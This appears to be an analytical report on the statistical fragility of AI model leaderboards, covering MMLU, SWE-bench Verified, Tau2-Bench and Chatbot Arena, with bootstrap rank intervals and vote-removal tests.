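Models' scores on translated MMLU predicted their scores on exams with similar material well, but were a poor guide to their knowledge of facts about Sweden. With model size and reading ability in the language accounted for, MMLU scores still clearly helped predict scores on four of the seven local tests, including Skolprov, but not on SwedishFacts. SwedishFacts was the only test without multiple-choice answers, so the format may explain part of the difference.

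τ was a poor guide to whether the top models matched. Skolprov had the highest τ in the table but shared only one of its top three models with translated MMLU. Only 31 of the Danish exam questions weren't culturally sensitive. On those, τ was just 0.66, but the top five models were the same as on similar MMLU questions, and the many swaps were further down the ranking.

### Three checks on a pair of models

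Oh (2026), in *Position*, argues that researchers often call a model "state of the art" when they have shown only that it has the best average score. Readers may take the phrase to mean that the model is better by a meaningful amount, that it wins on most tasks, and that its lead doesn't depend on just a few of them. Oh tests these three assumptions for pairs of models.

Let A be the model with the better average, k the number of datasets, and δ the lead of A over B on one dataset. Then:

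- effect size = mean of δ ÷ standard deviation of δ
- win rate = number of datasets where δ is above zero ÷ k
- breakdown point = smallest number of datasets whose removal erases or reverses A's average lead ÷ k

A pair passes if its effect size is above 0.2, its win rate above 60% and its breakdown point above 20%. For MMLU, each subject counts as a dataset.

Suppose A's leads over B on five datasets are 10, 2, −1, −1 and −2 points. The mean is 1.6 and the standard deviation 4.9, so the effect size is 0.32, which passes. But the pair fails the win-rate check, because A wins on only two of the five datasets (40%). It also fails the breakdown-point check, because removing just the dataset with the 10-point lead (20% of the datasets) puts B ahead.

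The three checks overlap more than this example suggests. If the leads follow a normal distribution, a win rate of 60% corresponds to an effect size of 0.25, and a breakdown point of 20% to an effect size of 0.35. The breakdown check is then the strictest, so any pair that passes it also passes the other two. Those two add information mainly when the distribution of leads is skewed.

### Results on ten leaderboards

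Oh applied the checks to every pair among the top 20 models on each leaderboard (14 models for the time-series benchmark). The last column shows the share of pairs that differed significantly on a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which tests whether one model tends to beat another across datasets.

| Leaderboard | Datasets | Fail effect size | Fail win rate | Fail breakdown point | Fail at least one | Significant difference |
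|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | 57 | 23.2% | 33.7% | 35.3% | 39.5% | 74.7% |
| Open VLM (images and text) | 29 | 25.8% | 20.5% | 40.5% | 42.1% | 64.2% |
| LiveBench (language) | 21 | 21.6% | 39.5% | 35.8% | 44.2% | 49.5% |
| Open ASR (speech recognition) | 8 | 30.0% | 34.7% | 32.1% | 45.8% | 8.9% |
| VBench (video generation) | 16 | 21.6% | 34.2% | 47.4% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| TabArena, numerical predictions | 13 | 3.2% | 46.8% | 54.7% | 58.4% | 38.4% |
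| TabArena, three or more classes | 8 | 43.7% | 41.6% | 51.6% | 58.9% | 7.4% |
| TabArena, two classes | 30 | 27.9% | 37.9% | 58.9% | 61.1% | 43.7% |
| TSFM-Bench (time series), absolute error | 72 | 28.6% | 46.2% | 57.1% | 61.5% | 58.2% |
| TSFM-Bench (time series), squared error | 72 | 54.9% | 60.4% | 74.7% | 74.7% | 64.8% |

Across all ten rankings, 891 of 1,702 pairs (52%) failed at least one check. The rankings come from seven projects, because TabArena supplies three and TSFM-Bench two. The two TSFM-Bench rows use the same models and datasets and differ only in whether the errors are squared. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so a few unusual datasets can largely determine the average. The 72 datasets are 18 distinct ones, each counted several times because Oh treats forecasts over different lengths of time as separate tasks.

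For TabArena's 13 datasets with numerical predictions, a single dataset seems to have decided almost every comparison between models. The average effect size was 0.28, and it hardly varied between pairs. When one dataset's gap is far larger than all the others, the effect size is about 1 ÷ √k for k datasets, which is 0.28 for 13. The errors are in the units of whatever the model predicts, so datasets with larger numbers can dominate the mean, as with the Atari scores. TabArena's own leaderboard uses Elo ratings, so its published ranking doesn't have this problem.

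A pair can also pass all three checks without good evidence of a difference. On Open ASR, 54% of pairs passed, but only 9% differed significantly. Multiplying the effect size by √k, where k is the number of subjects or datasets, gives the ratio of a gap to its standard error. An effect size of 0.2 means a ratio of 1.5 with 57 subjects, but only 0.6 with eight datasets. Oh's thresholds do not adjust for k. They describe how consistent a lead was on the datasets used, so an evaluator still needs a significance test to judge whether the lead could be due to chance.

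### The top of the list and the number of subjects

On HELM MMLU, failures were most common among the highest-ranked models. Among the top ten, 53.3% of pairs failed at least one check, compared with 39.5% among the top 20 and 20.5% among the top 60. Oh points out that state-of-the-art claims concentrate in the top ten. The top model led the runner-up by only 0.07 percentage points.

Some of this decline is inevitable because a list of 60 models includes many pairs that are far apart, such as 1st and 60th, and those pairs pass easily. Showing that the top of the ranking is especially unstable would require comparing the top ten with other groups of ten adjacent models, such as those in places 31 to 40.

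Oh also recalculated the results with fewer subjects, still using the top 20 models. The failure rate was 30.0% with seven subjects, 40.5% with 27 and 39.5% with all 57. Oh concludes that adding tasks doesn't make rankings less fragile. That is to be expected by these measures, because the effect size, win rate and breakdown point all describe how a lead is spread over subjects, and that spread doesn't shrink as the number of subjects grows. More subjects do make the average more certain. If subjects are a random sample, going from seven to 57 cuts the standard error by almost two-thirds.

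### Thresholds and the case for the mean

The failure rates depend on the thresholds, which Oh presents as lenient conventions rather than requirements. When Oh lowered the required win rate from 60% to 50%, the share of pairs failing at least one check on HELM MMLU fell only from 39.5% to 35.3%, and the time-series maximum stayed at 74.7%. This is a weak test of the thresholds because most of the failing pairs still fail the stricter breakdown check. Oh also states that the rates stay above 50% on all ten leaderboards under the most lenient thresholds, but the HELM MMLU figures contradict this.

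The 50% win rate is easier to interpret on its own. In 14.7% of model pairs on HELM MMLU, the model with the higher average won in no more than half of the subjects. On the time-series benchmark with squared errors, the figure was 45.1%. These are the clearest cases of averages making two models look less evenly matched than they are, and on MMLU they are much rarer than the failures counted in the headline rate.

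Oh partly accepts the objection that a mean is enough for many practical decisions. A mean helps identify good models but doesn't justify a claim of general superiority. Oh's example is a buyer who picks a chemistry tutor by its overall MMLU score and then finds it is weak at chemistry.

The objection is stronger than this example suggests. For someone whose questions resemble MMLU's mix of subjects, the mean estimates what they care about, even if the lead comes from a few subjects. The breakdown check removes the leader's best subjects, which is a worst case that few users would face. Even someone buying a chemistry tutor may not choose better by looking only at the chemistry score, because 100 questions are often too few to separate the models. As a compromise, Xie and colleagues propose estimating a model's ability in each subject partly from its results in the others. This works best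 when subjects are closely related, as most of MMLU's are.

### The same questions in another format

Rankings can also change when the questions stay the same. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) made small changes to multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, including reordering the options and changing how the evaluator determines which option a model chose. Some models moved by as many as eight places.

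*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) repeated this kind of test with newer models. Twelve models answered 3,679 questions from MMLU and three other benchmarks in 26 setups. In 24 setups, which combined four prompt formats with six orders of the options, the model wrote an answer. In the other two, the evaluator calculated the probability the model assigned to each option, adjusted for length, and took the most probable one.

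Gemma4-31b ranked first in the standard setup with 88%, but scored only 31% in another. Four models came first in at least one setup. Two of them took 24 of the 26 first places, with typical leads of about 180 and 100 questions respectively, so the choice of setup can change which model leads by a clear margin. The other two led in one setup each, one by a single question and the other by three.

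The largest change was Mixtral-8x7b's rise from 11th to first. Mixtral never scored above 66%, so it can have led only where every stronger model did badly. Parupudi found that scoring by probability instead of by written answers made more difference than the prompt format or the order of the options, but considers all 26 setups equally defensible because researchers use both scoring methods. However, a ranking based on written answers is more relevant to someone who will read a chatbot's answers.

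Parupudi also argues that the order of neighbouring models comes almost entirely from questions whose result depends on the setup. For each pair of neighbours, Parupudi looked only at questions that each model got either right in all 26 setups or wrong in all 26. Five of the 11 pairs had identical results on these questions, and four more differed on only one. But the filter is so strict that, in those four pairs, only 75 to 158 of the 3,679 questions passed it. Two models differ on such a question only if one is right all 26 times and the other is wrong all 26 times, which is unlikely for models of similar ability when a guess is right a quarter of the time. So near-ties on these questions are weak evidence that the models are equally good.

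These results don't necessarily conflict with Neuhof and Benjamini's finding that prompts matter less than subjects. Neuhof and Benjamini averaged each model's score over 100 prompts, and the standard error of such an average is only a tenth of the standard deviation across prompts. A ranking based on a single prompt is subject to the full variation.

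## SWE-bench Verified by repository

SWE-bench Verified is a coding benchmark whose tasks come from 12 software projects, which makes it useful for separating chance from real differences between domains. In one analysis of 173 systems, the top tier contained either 13 systems or four, depending on how the researchers treated the projects. Much of that difference is probably not due to the projects themselves.

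### 500 tasks in 12 repositories

Each task gives an AI system a project's code, called a repository, and a real report of a fault or missing feature, taken from GitHub, a site where developers share code. The system edits the code, and hidden tests check the result. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that human annotators expected about 90% of the tasks to take an experienced engineer less than an hour.

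Each leaderboard entry combines a language model with a scaffold, the software that lets the model search files and run commands. The scaffold can affect the score a lot. Claude 3.7 scored 62.3% with one scaffold and 70.2% with another.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company stopped reporting scores because many of the tasks models failed had faulty tests and leading models had seen some of the solutions in training.

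*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Django, a framework for building websites, supplies 231 of the 500 tasks and Flask supplies one. The five repositories with the fewest tasks together supply about 40.

A separate ranking for each repository would therefore be mostly noise. If two systems disagree on 20% of tasks, the gap between their scores has a standard error of about 16 points on a repository with eight tasks. The only well-balanced comparison is Django (231 tasks) against all other repositories combined (269 tasks). Even there, the gap between a single pair of systems would have to differ by about 8 points or more between the two groups for an interaction test to detect it.

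### Why the top score is too high

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examines how certain the overall ranking is, starting with a bias in the winning score. A system's score reflects both its ability and its luck with the particular tasks. Ranking by score tends to put lucky systems first, so the leader would usually score lower on new tasks. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

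In one simulation, two systems have true success rates of 50% and 50.5%, and each attempts 500 tasks. The winner scores 51.5% on average, but its true rate averages 50.3%. The worse system wins 43% of the time. If the true gap is 10 points instead, the better system nearly always wins, and its average score almost matches its true rate.

This bias can arise even if no answers leaked and the benchmark has no other fault, so keeping the test private doesn't prevent it. Adding tasks reduces it, but Xu and colleagues estimate that halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

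### Redrawing the leaderboard

Their method is a variant of the bootstrap that draws fewer tasks than the benchmark contains. For SWE-bench Verified it works as follows:

1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random with replacement, keeping every system's result on each task.
2. Rank all 173 systems on those tasks.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times.
4. In each redraw, subtract the first-place system's score on all 500 tasks from its score on the redraw. Average these differences and multiply by √(268 ÷ 500), or 0.73, because a smaller test exaggerates luck. The result is the estimated inflation for first place, and the same calculation works for every other place.
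5. Tabulate how often each system takes each place. This table is the rank probability matrix.
6. Give each system a rank interval by cutting off the lowest 10% and highest 10% of its results.
7. Go down the leaderboard, adding systems to a tier for as long as all their intervals share at least one rank. Then start a new tier.

The method draws fewer tasks because one of two equally good systems will usually lead on the original 500 by chance. In a full-size bootstrap, that system wins too often, so the estimated effect of luck is too small. A smaller draw adds noise, which makes the accidental lead matter less. In simulations modelled on SWE-bench Verified, the winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average. The method reduced this error to 0.21 points, compared with 0.46 for a full-size bootstrap.

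However, smaller draws also hide some real differences, because noise in the scores is about 1.37 times as large with 268 tasks as with 500. Step 4 corrects for the extra noise but steps 5 to 7 don't, so the rank intervals describe a benchmark about half as large as the real one.

### Thirteen systems in the leading tier

The researchers used the leaderboard as it stood in February 2026. Scores have since reached 93.9%, according to a comment by one of the benchmark's creators in Hacker News' *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. These were the top seven entries at the time:

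| System | Score | Adjusted score | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| live-SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 1–6 |
| Sonar with Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 1–6 |
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 78.2% | 1–7 |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 76.7% | 2–13 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 76.2% | 3–15 |
| EPAM AI/Run with Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.8% | 76.2% | 3–15 |
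| mini-SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 76.2% | 3–16 |

The estimated inflation is 1.12 points for first place alone. Because two systems tied, both scores were reduced by 0.90 points, the average of the estimates for first and second place.

The tied leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the redraws. TRAE, which solved two fewer tasks, came first in 26.4%. The leading tier has 13 systems, whose intervals all include sixth place, but only three of the seven systems in the table have intervals that include first place.

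Using 95% intervals instead of 80% intervals also expands the leading tier from 13 systems to 24.

Xu and colleagues compare the inflation with the size of the gains that set new records. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. This is a reason to doubt records set by small margins, but the comparison is rough because luck had probably inflated the previous record too. Comparing the new leader directly with the old one, on the tasks that only one of them solved, would give better evidence.

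### Three assumptions about repositories

The method above treats the 500 tasks as independent draws from one large population. But tasks from the same repository share code and conventions, and a model that has learned Django well may do better on all the Django tasks. Xu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis in two other ways.

Their main method is pooled resampling, which ignores repositories. Django might supply 42% of the tasks in one redraw and 50% in the next.

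Stratified resampling draws from each repository separately, in proportion to its size, so Django always supplies 124 of the 268 tasks. It assumes that a new version of the benchmark would keep the same mix of repositories and that tasks within a repository are independent.

Cluster resampling allows for correlation between results on tasks from the same repository. It keeps all 500 tasks but varies each repository's effect on the scores. Suppose a system scores 80% overall and 85% on Django. Django makes up 46% of the benchmark, so the 5-point difference contributes 2.3 points to the overall score. Each redraw multiplies those 2.3 points by a random number between about −1.2 and 1.2 and adds the result to the system's score. Within a redraw, every system gets the same multiplier for Django, and each other repository has its own multiplier.

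| Scheme | Inflation of first place | Systems in leading tier | Total tiers | First-place shares of the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 1.12 points | 13 | 15 | 30.5%, 29.0%, 26.4% |
| Stratified | 1.20 points | 12 | 15 | 29.0%, 29.4%, 26.2% |
| Cluster | 1.16 points | 4 | 24 | 30.6%, 29.1%, 33.8% |

The first two schemes agree, as one would expect. Suppose two systems disagree on 20% of tasks, and the average gap between them varies across repositories with a standard deviation of 5 points. On a single task the gap is 100, 0 or −100 points, which gives a variance of about 2,000. Variation between repositories accounts for only 25 of that, so fixing the mix of repositories removes about 1% of the noise.

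The same 5-point variation would matter far more under clustering. Averaging over 500 independent tasks reduces the variance of 2,000 to 4. But a shared Django effect doesn't average out over Django's tasks, and it alone would add (0.46 × 5)², or about 5.3. If repositories matter, clustering should make the ranking less certain and the leading tier larger, but the tier shrank from 13 systems to four.

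The most likely explanation is that the schemes use different amounts of data. Cluster resampling uses all 500 tasks, while the pooled scheme draws 268, so its noise is 1.37 times as large. Django widens the gap because it makes up nearly half the benchmark. It pulls the overall score towards its own, so its deviation from that score looks small. If tasks were independent, this alone would lower the cluster scheme's noise by about 11%. Together, the two effects would make pooled resampling disturb the scores about 1.5 times as much as cluster resampling, even if repositories made no difference.

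Results from four other versions of SWE-bench fit this explanation. Clustering shrank the leading tier in three of them and left it unchanged in the fourth. One of the three, SWE-bench Multilingual, has 41 repositories, so having few repositories can't be the whole reason.

The inflation estimates are easier to compare because the pooled and stratified figures are corrected for size. Xu and colleagues conclude that shared repository effects barely change the inflation, but there may be a small effect. The pooled estimate falls as the draws get larger, from 1.34 points with 144 tasks to 1.12 with 268. If that trend continues, the estimate would be about 0.9 with all 500 tasks, somewhat below the 1.16 from clustering.

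The tier of four is therefore poor evidence that the top of the ranking is more certain than the pooled result suggests. With clustering, the top three systems together took first place in 93.5% of redraws, up from 85.9%. But the third-ranked system now came first most often, so there is still no clear leader. Xu and colleagues call clustering a stress test because their mathematical results assume independent tasks and there are only 12 repositories. Running the pooled scheme with all 500 tasks would show how much of the tier's drop from 13 systems to four is due to the number of tasks.

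### Tau2-Bench by customer-service domain

The researchers also applied the pooled method to Tau2-Bench, which tests AI agents on customer-service requests in three domains. They compared seven models:

| Domain | Tasks | Leader's score | Adjusted score | Models in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| Retail | 114 | 84.2% | 82.0% | 5 |
| Telecom | 114 | 98.2% | 98.1% | 1 |

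Telecom has a clear leader and retail doesn't, even though they have the same number of tasks, partly because scores near 100% vary less by chance. If each task is scored pass or fail, a score of 98.2% on 114 tasks has a standard error of about 1.2 points, compared with 3.4 points for a score of 84.2%.

The telecom leader came first in 94.3% of the pooled redraws. Clustering the tasks into three types of customer problem lowered that to 75.5% and raised the estimated inflation from 0.18 points to 1.05. The clustered redraws again used the full number of tasks, which should have made the lead look more secure. The fall therefore suggests that the leader's advantage varies with the type of problem, though three groups are too few to estimate that variation well.

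The lead also depends on the width of the intervals and on which models the researchers included. Under the pooled scheme, the leading tier grows to two models with 90% intervals and three with 95% intervals. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists two models at 99.3% and another at 98.9%, a gap smaller than the 0.9 points that one of its 114 tasks is worth.

### What the method takes for granted

All three schemes reuse one fixed set of results, so they don't show how much a system's score would change if it attempted the same tasks again. They also assume that the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are a fair sample of some larger population, although human reviewers chose them partly for having clear descriptions and suitable tests. The 12 repositories are all popular open-source Python projects, so the results are weak evidence about a company's private code or other programming languages.

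The correction can also subtract too much when the leader really is well ahead. In the simulation with a 10-point gap, the true inflation was less than 0.01 points, but the correction subtracted 0.18 points on average.

Resampling can't detect faulty grading either, because each redraw reuses the original pass/fail results. Yu and colleagues wrote stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on solutions from the top 30 systems on an earlier leaderboard. About 20% of the solutions that had passed now failed. In one Django task, 25 solutions worked when a password was text but not when it was a number, and the original tests used only text passwords.

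TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code, which came first in 26% of the pooled redraws, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro rose from second to first with 65.4%. Language models wrote the new tests, so some may reject correct solutions, but the researchers checked for this and loosened tests that were too narrow.

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers to review solutions that had passed the tests, and found that they would not merge many of them. The maintainers came from three repositories that supply 95 of the benchmark's tasks. The study didn't cover Django, which supplies more tasks than any other repository.

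### Different work in the same repository

Splitting the results by repository varies the project but not the type of work, since every task asks for a fix to a reported issue. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) instead used only Django and tested three other kinds of work, with 359 items each: writing a missing function from its description, completing a half-written function, and repairing a broken one.

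The study compared three general models with seven versions that other groups had trained further for SWE-bench. The extra training had raised SWE-bench scores by 13 to 33 points. On the Django tests, it raised the score in eight of 21 comparisons and lowered it in 13. Six of the eight gains were in writing functions, where they ranged from 0.3 to 4.7 points, so the training may have helped a little there.

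Across the ten models, the published SWE-bench scores give a ranking that agrees with the ranking for writing functions at a τ of 0.56. The τ is 0.20 for repair and 0.07 for completion, which is almost no relationship. For example, Qwen3-32B beats Qwen2.5-Coder-32B by 23% to 7% on SWE-bench but loses by 43.5% to 60.2% on completion. The completion test has 359 items, so that 17-point gap is far too large to be chance.

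These values probably overstate how much ordinary leaderboards would disagree, because only seven of the ten models were specially prepared for SWE-bench. The Django tests also gave models no scaffold, and two of the specially trained models sometimes failed to follow the required answer format. But most of the seven did, so formatting can't explain the whole pattern. A firm that wants a model to complete code as its engineers type therefore can't rely on a SWE-bench ranking, even if the order is identical in all 12 repositories.

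## Chatbot Arena by prompt type and with votes removed

SWE-bench checks each solution with tests, but much of what people ask a chatbot has no right answer to test. Chatbot Arena, a voting site now called Arena, ranks models by people's preferences. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) described the site when it had about 240,000 votes. By 22 November 2026, its main text ranking used 9.2 million votes on 427 models. The model that led the ranking on that date also ranked first for some kinds of prompt, but not for others. Removing just two votes from an older set changed which model ranked first.

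### From votes to ratings

A plain win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena avoids this with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also ranks sports teams. Each model has a score θ, and the chance that model i beats model j depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θi − θj)).

Chatbot Arena gives models the scores that make the actual votes most likely. It counts each win or loss twice and each tie as one win and one loss, as Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*.

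Suppose A beats C in 60 of 100 votes, B beats C in 75 of 100, and voters never compare A with B. The odds are 1.5 to 1 for A against C and 3 to 1 for B against C. The formula implies that B would beat A at odds of 3 ÷ 1.5, or 2 to 1, a 67% chance. Arena converts the scores to a chess-like scale on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so A is 70 points above C and B is 191 points above C. If voters did compare A with B and A won most of the votes, no scores could match all three results, and the formula would produce a compromise.

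Separate rankings by prompt type can show that a model is good at mathematics and poor at fiction, which a single score can't. Each ranking has fewer votes, though, so its scores are less precise. For a model with n votes against evenly matched opponents, the 95% margin of error is about 680 ÷ √n points, or 22 points for 1,000 votes, 7 for 10,000 and 2 for 100,000.

### Rankings by prompt category

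Arena's categories depend on automatic labels. For *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024), LMSYS, which then ran the site, used a language model to check over a million prompts against criteria such as specificity, domain knowledge and problem-solving. About 20% met six or more of the criteria. People's votes still determined the ranking.

The table shows where the ten highest-rated models in the main ranking from Arena (2026) stood in four categories on the same day. "High" is a setting that makes a model reason for longer.

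| Model | Overall | Hard prompts | Software and IT | Mathematics | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 1 | 1 | not in top 15 | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Muse Wonder | 4 | 4 | 3 | 13 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 7 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
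| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 | 14 | not in top 15 | 10 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9 | 10 | not in top 15 | 2 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 10 | 9 | 5 | 15 | 11 |
| *Share of all votes* | 100% | 48% | 33% | 8% | 16% |

Gemini 4 Carbon kept first place in two of the four categories. In mathematics, it may rank below 15th or be one of the 17 models that the list leaves out.

Arena's hard-prompt ranking is close to its overall ranking, with a τ of 0.82 among these ten models. This is weak evidence of stability, because almost half of the overall votes come from hard prompts. Comparing mathematics with creative writing is more informative, because they probably share few votes. Among the nine models whose rank is known in both, τ is only 0.28.

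These are ten of the best models, and only 26 points separate them overall, so noise could account for some of the disagreement. The largest change is between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Fable 5.1 leads by 21 points in Arena's mathematics ranking and trails by 33 in the creative-writing ranking, a change of 54 points. If each model had 2,000 votes in each category, that change would be about 3.5 standard errors, enough to remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 36 pairs. With 1,000 votes each, it would be about 2.5, which isn't enough.

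Carbon's leads over Argon are less secure. They are 7 points overall, 2 on hard prompts and 1 in Arena's software and IT ranking. Each model would need about 20,000 votes for a 7-point lead to reach two standard errors, and about a million for a 1-point lead. The software category has 3.1 million votes across all 427 models, too few to determine which of the two is better.

According to Arena, its narrower coding category had 1.15 million votes in May 2026, and Claude Opus 4.7 led it with a rating of 1,563.

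Rankings also vary by category further down the list. GPT-4.5 ranks 160th in mathematics and 71st in creative writing, while GPT-5 (High) ranks 109th and 163rd. Adjacent models in this part of the lists are about 0.8 points apart on average, so GPT-5 (High) leads GPT-4.5 by roughly 40 points in mathematics and trails it by roughly 70 in creative writing. Those gaps are too large to be noise unless the models have very few votes.

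LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* already showed the same pattern when Gemini 3 Pro was first overall. Of the seven other rankings it listed, Gemini 3 Pro came first in two and no lower than fourth in the rest. Claude Opus 4.5, fifth overall, came first in three.

Rankings by language can have far fewer votes. In December 2025, the French ranking in LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) had 52,096 votes for 178 models. A model from Baidu was first with a rating of 1,503, but it had only 179 votes and a margin of error of 47 points, so its plausible rank ran from first to 38th. The winner's curse is strongest for models with so few votes.

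### Adjusting for length and formatting

Voters may prefer an answer because it is long or neatly laid out. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024) introduced a ranking that adjusts for answer length and for the number of headings, bold phrases and list items. The adjustment adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula for each difference in style and estimates the weight of each term from the votes.

Suppose the longer answer wins 60% of the time when two equally good models are compared. A model that always gives the longer answer and wins 60% of its votes against equally good opponents then gets no credit for the wins above 50%.

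On hard prompts, adjusting for length and layout put Claude 3.5 Sonnet level with ChatGPT-4o in first place and raised Llama 3.1 405B to third. Those models are long out of date, but the choice between the two rankings still matters. The adjusted ranking estimates which model people would prefer if both answers had the same length and layout, so it suits a firm that will impose its own format. The unadjusted ranking is better for someone who will read the answers as they come. The adjustment can also discount real differences in quality, since an answer may be longer because it includes a necessary step.

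### A separate ranking for each prompt

Even a category such as software mixes many kinds of request. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) gives the example of SQL, a language for querying databases, which accounted for only 0.6% of prompts. The paper estimates that a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 SQL votes, and that collecting that many would take around a million votes in total.

That estimate looks low for today's list. If SQL's share hasn't changed, about 55,000 of the 9.2 million votes are on SQL. If those were spread evenly over 427 models, each model would have about 260 votes and a margin of 42 points, which is wider than the gap between first and 15th place overall.

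The researchers propose predicting the ranking with a language model they trained on past votes, which reads a prompt and outputs a Bradley–Terry score for every model on the leaderboard. Someone can enter a single prompt or a set of prompts and get one ranking for the whole input. The method uses votes from similar prompts, much as Xie and colleagues proposed estimating a model's ability in one MMLU subject partly from its results in others.

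A ranking predicted for a single prompt is harder to check, because no single prompt gets enough votes to confirm it. Researchers can test only whether the predictions are right on average over many prompts. The predictions are likely to be worst for unusual requests, where the method has few similar votes to learn from and where a user would most want a separate ranking. Keeping the system up to date also takes work, because someone must retrain it with votes on each new model before it can score that model. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists five additions to the text ranking on 25 September 2026 alone.

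### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues tested the ranking in a different way. They looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so they estimated the effect of each vote:

1. Fit the Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes.
2. Take the leader and a close rival, and estimate how much removing each vote would change the gap between them.
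3. Pick the votes whose removal would shrink the gap most, and add up their estimated effects.
4. Remove those votes, fit the scores again and check whether the order has really changed.

The estimate in step 2 depends on how surprising each vote is. If a model had a 90% chance of winning, a loss is 0.9 below expectation and a win is 0.1 above, so removing the loss changes the model's score about nine times as much as removing the win. Any one vote affects the score less when the model has many votes.

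Step 4 ensures that every reported change is real. But the search can miss a smaller set of votes, especially when several votes have a large effect together and little effect individually.

Removing two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. The paper is inconsistent about which led at first. Both removed votes were losses by GPT-4-0125-preview, and removing a model's losses can only help it, so that version must have risen from second to first. It had lost to two much weaker models, once on a question about packaging Python code and once on a request for C++ project ideas. When the researchers showed GPT-5.1 the answers, it judged GPT-4's clearly better both times.

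That doesn't justify deleting the two votes. The other GPT-4 version probably also lost some odd votes, and removing only those that hurt one model would bias the comparison.

The two models were effectively tied. The researchers ran 100 trials, each removing a random 1% of votes, and the leader stayed first in 77. Removing 1% at random typically changes a gap by only about a tenth of its standard error, so a model with a real lead would nearly always stay first. Staying first in 77% of trials implies a gap of about 0.07 standard errors. With a gap that small, the leader would rank above the other model in only about 53% of ordinary bootstrap samples.

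The leader was much better separated from the other models. When the researchers excluded every vote involving the second-placed model, they had to remove 38 more votes to change the leader, and 63 when they excluded the models in second to fifth place.

Huang and colleagues also tested the site's more cautious ranking, which places one model below another only if their margins of error don't overlap. They had to remove 29 votes to change the group in first place, which added another model to it. This ranking also has near-ties, because a fraction of a point can determine whether two margins overlap.

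### More votes don't remove the sensitivity

In general, this sensitivity depends on the signal-to-noise ratio and doesn't disappear as data accumulate, according to the abstract of a 2026 keynote also called *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. An invented example shows why. A model leads its rival by 8 points, and the search removes the rival's most surprising losses, which came in matchups it had a 90% chance of winning. For simplicity, the leader's rating stays fixed.

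| Rival's votes | Standard error | Lead in standard errors | Removals needed | Share of rival's votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5.5 points | 1.5 | 51 | 1% |
| 500,000 | 0.55 points | 15 | 5,100 | 1% |

With a hundred times as many votes, the 8-point lead goes from doubtful to certain, but removing the right 1% of votes still erases it. The share that must be removed depends on the size of the lead, and 8 points is small, equivalent to a 51% chance of winning a vote. If removing a small share of votes changes the leader, the lead is small but may still be real. The bootstrap or the margin of error is the right check for whether it is real.

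### A fragile leader in a stable order

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, used a similar search on the same Chatbot Arena votes and six other sets of comparisons. They reversed votes as well as removing them, so that the loser became the winner. The table shows the fewest changes each study found that would replace the leader.

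| Data | Judges | Comparisons | Removals found by Huang and colleagues | Share | Removals found by Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Public | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 5 | 3 |
| NBA basketball | – | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% | 24 | 15 |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% | 9 | 6 |
| Vision Arena | Public | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% | 50 | 25 |
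| WebDev Arena | Public | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% | 179 | 12 |
| Search Arena | Public | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | – | – |
| MT-Bench | Language model | 2,400 | 40 | 1.67% | – | – |
| MT-Bench | Experts | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% | 92 | 46 |

The searches disagree in four of the six cases that both report in the table. Differences in how they treated ties may explain some of this, but either search can also miss the smallest set, so the counts are best read as upper limits. The search that found 179 for WebDev Arena almost certainly missed a smaller set, because the number of removals there is 15 times the number of reversals, compared with 1.5 to 2 times elsewhere.

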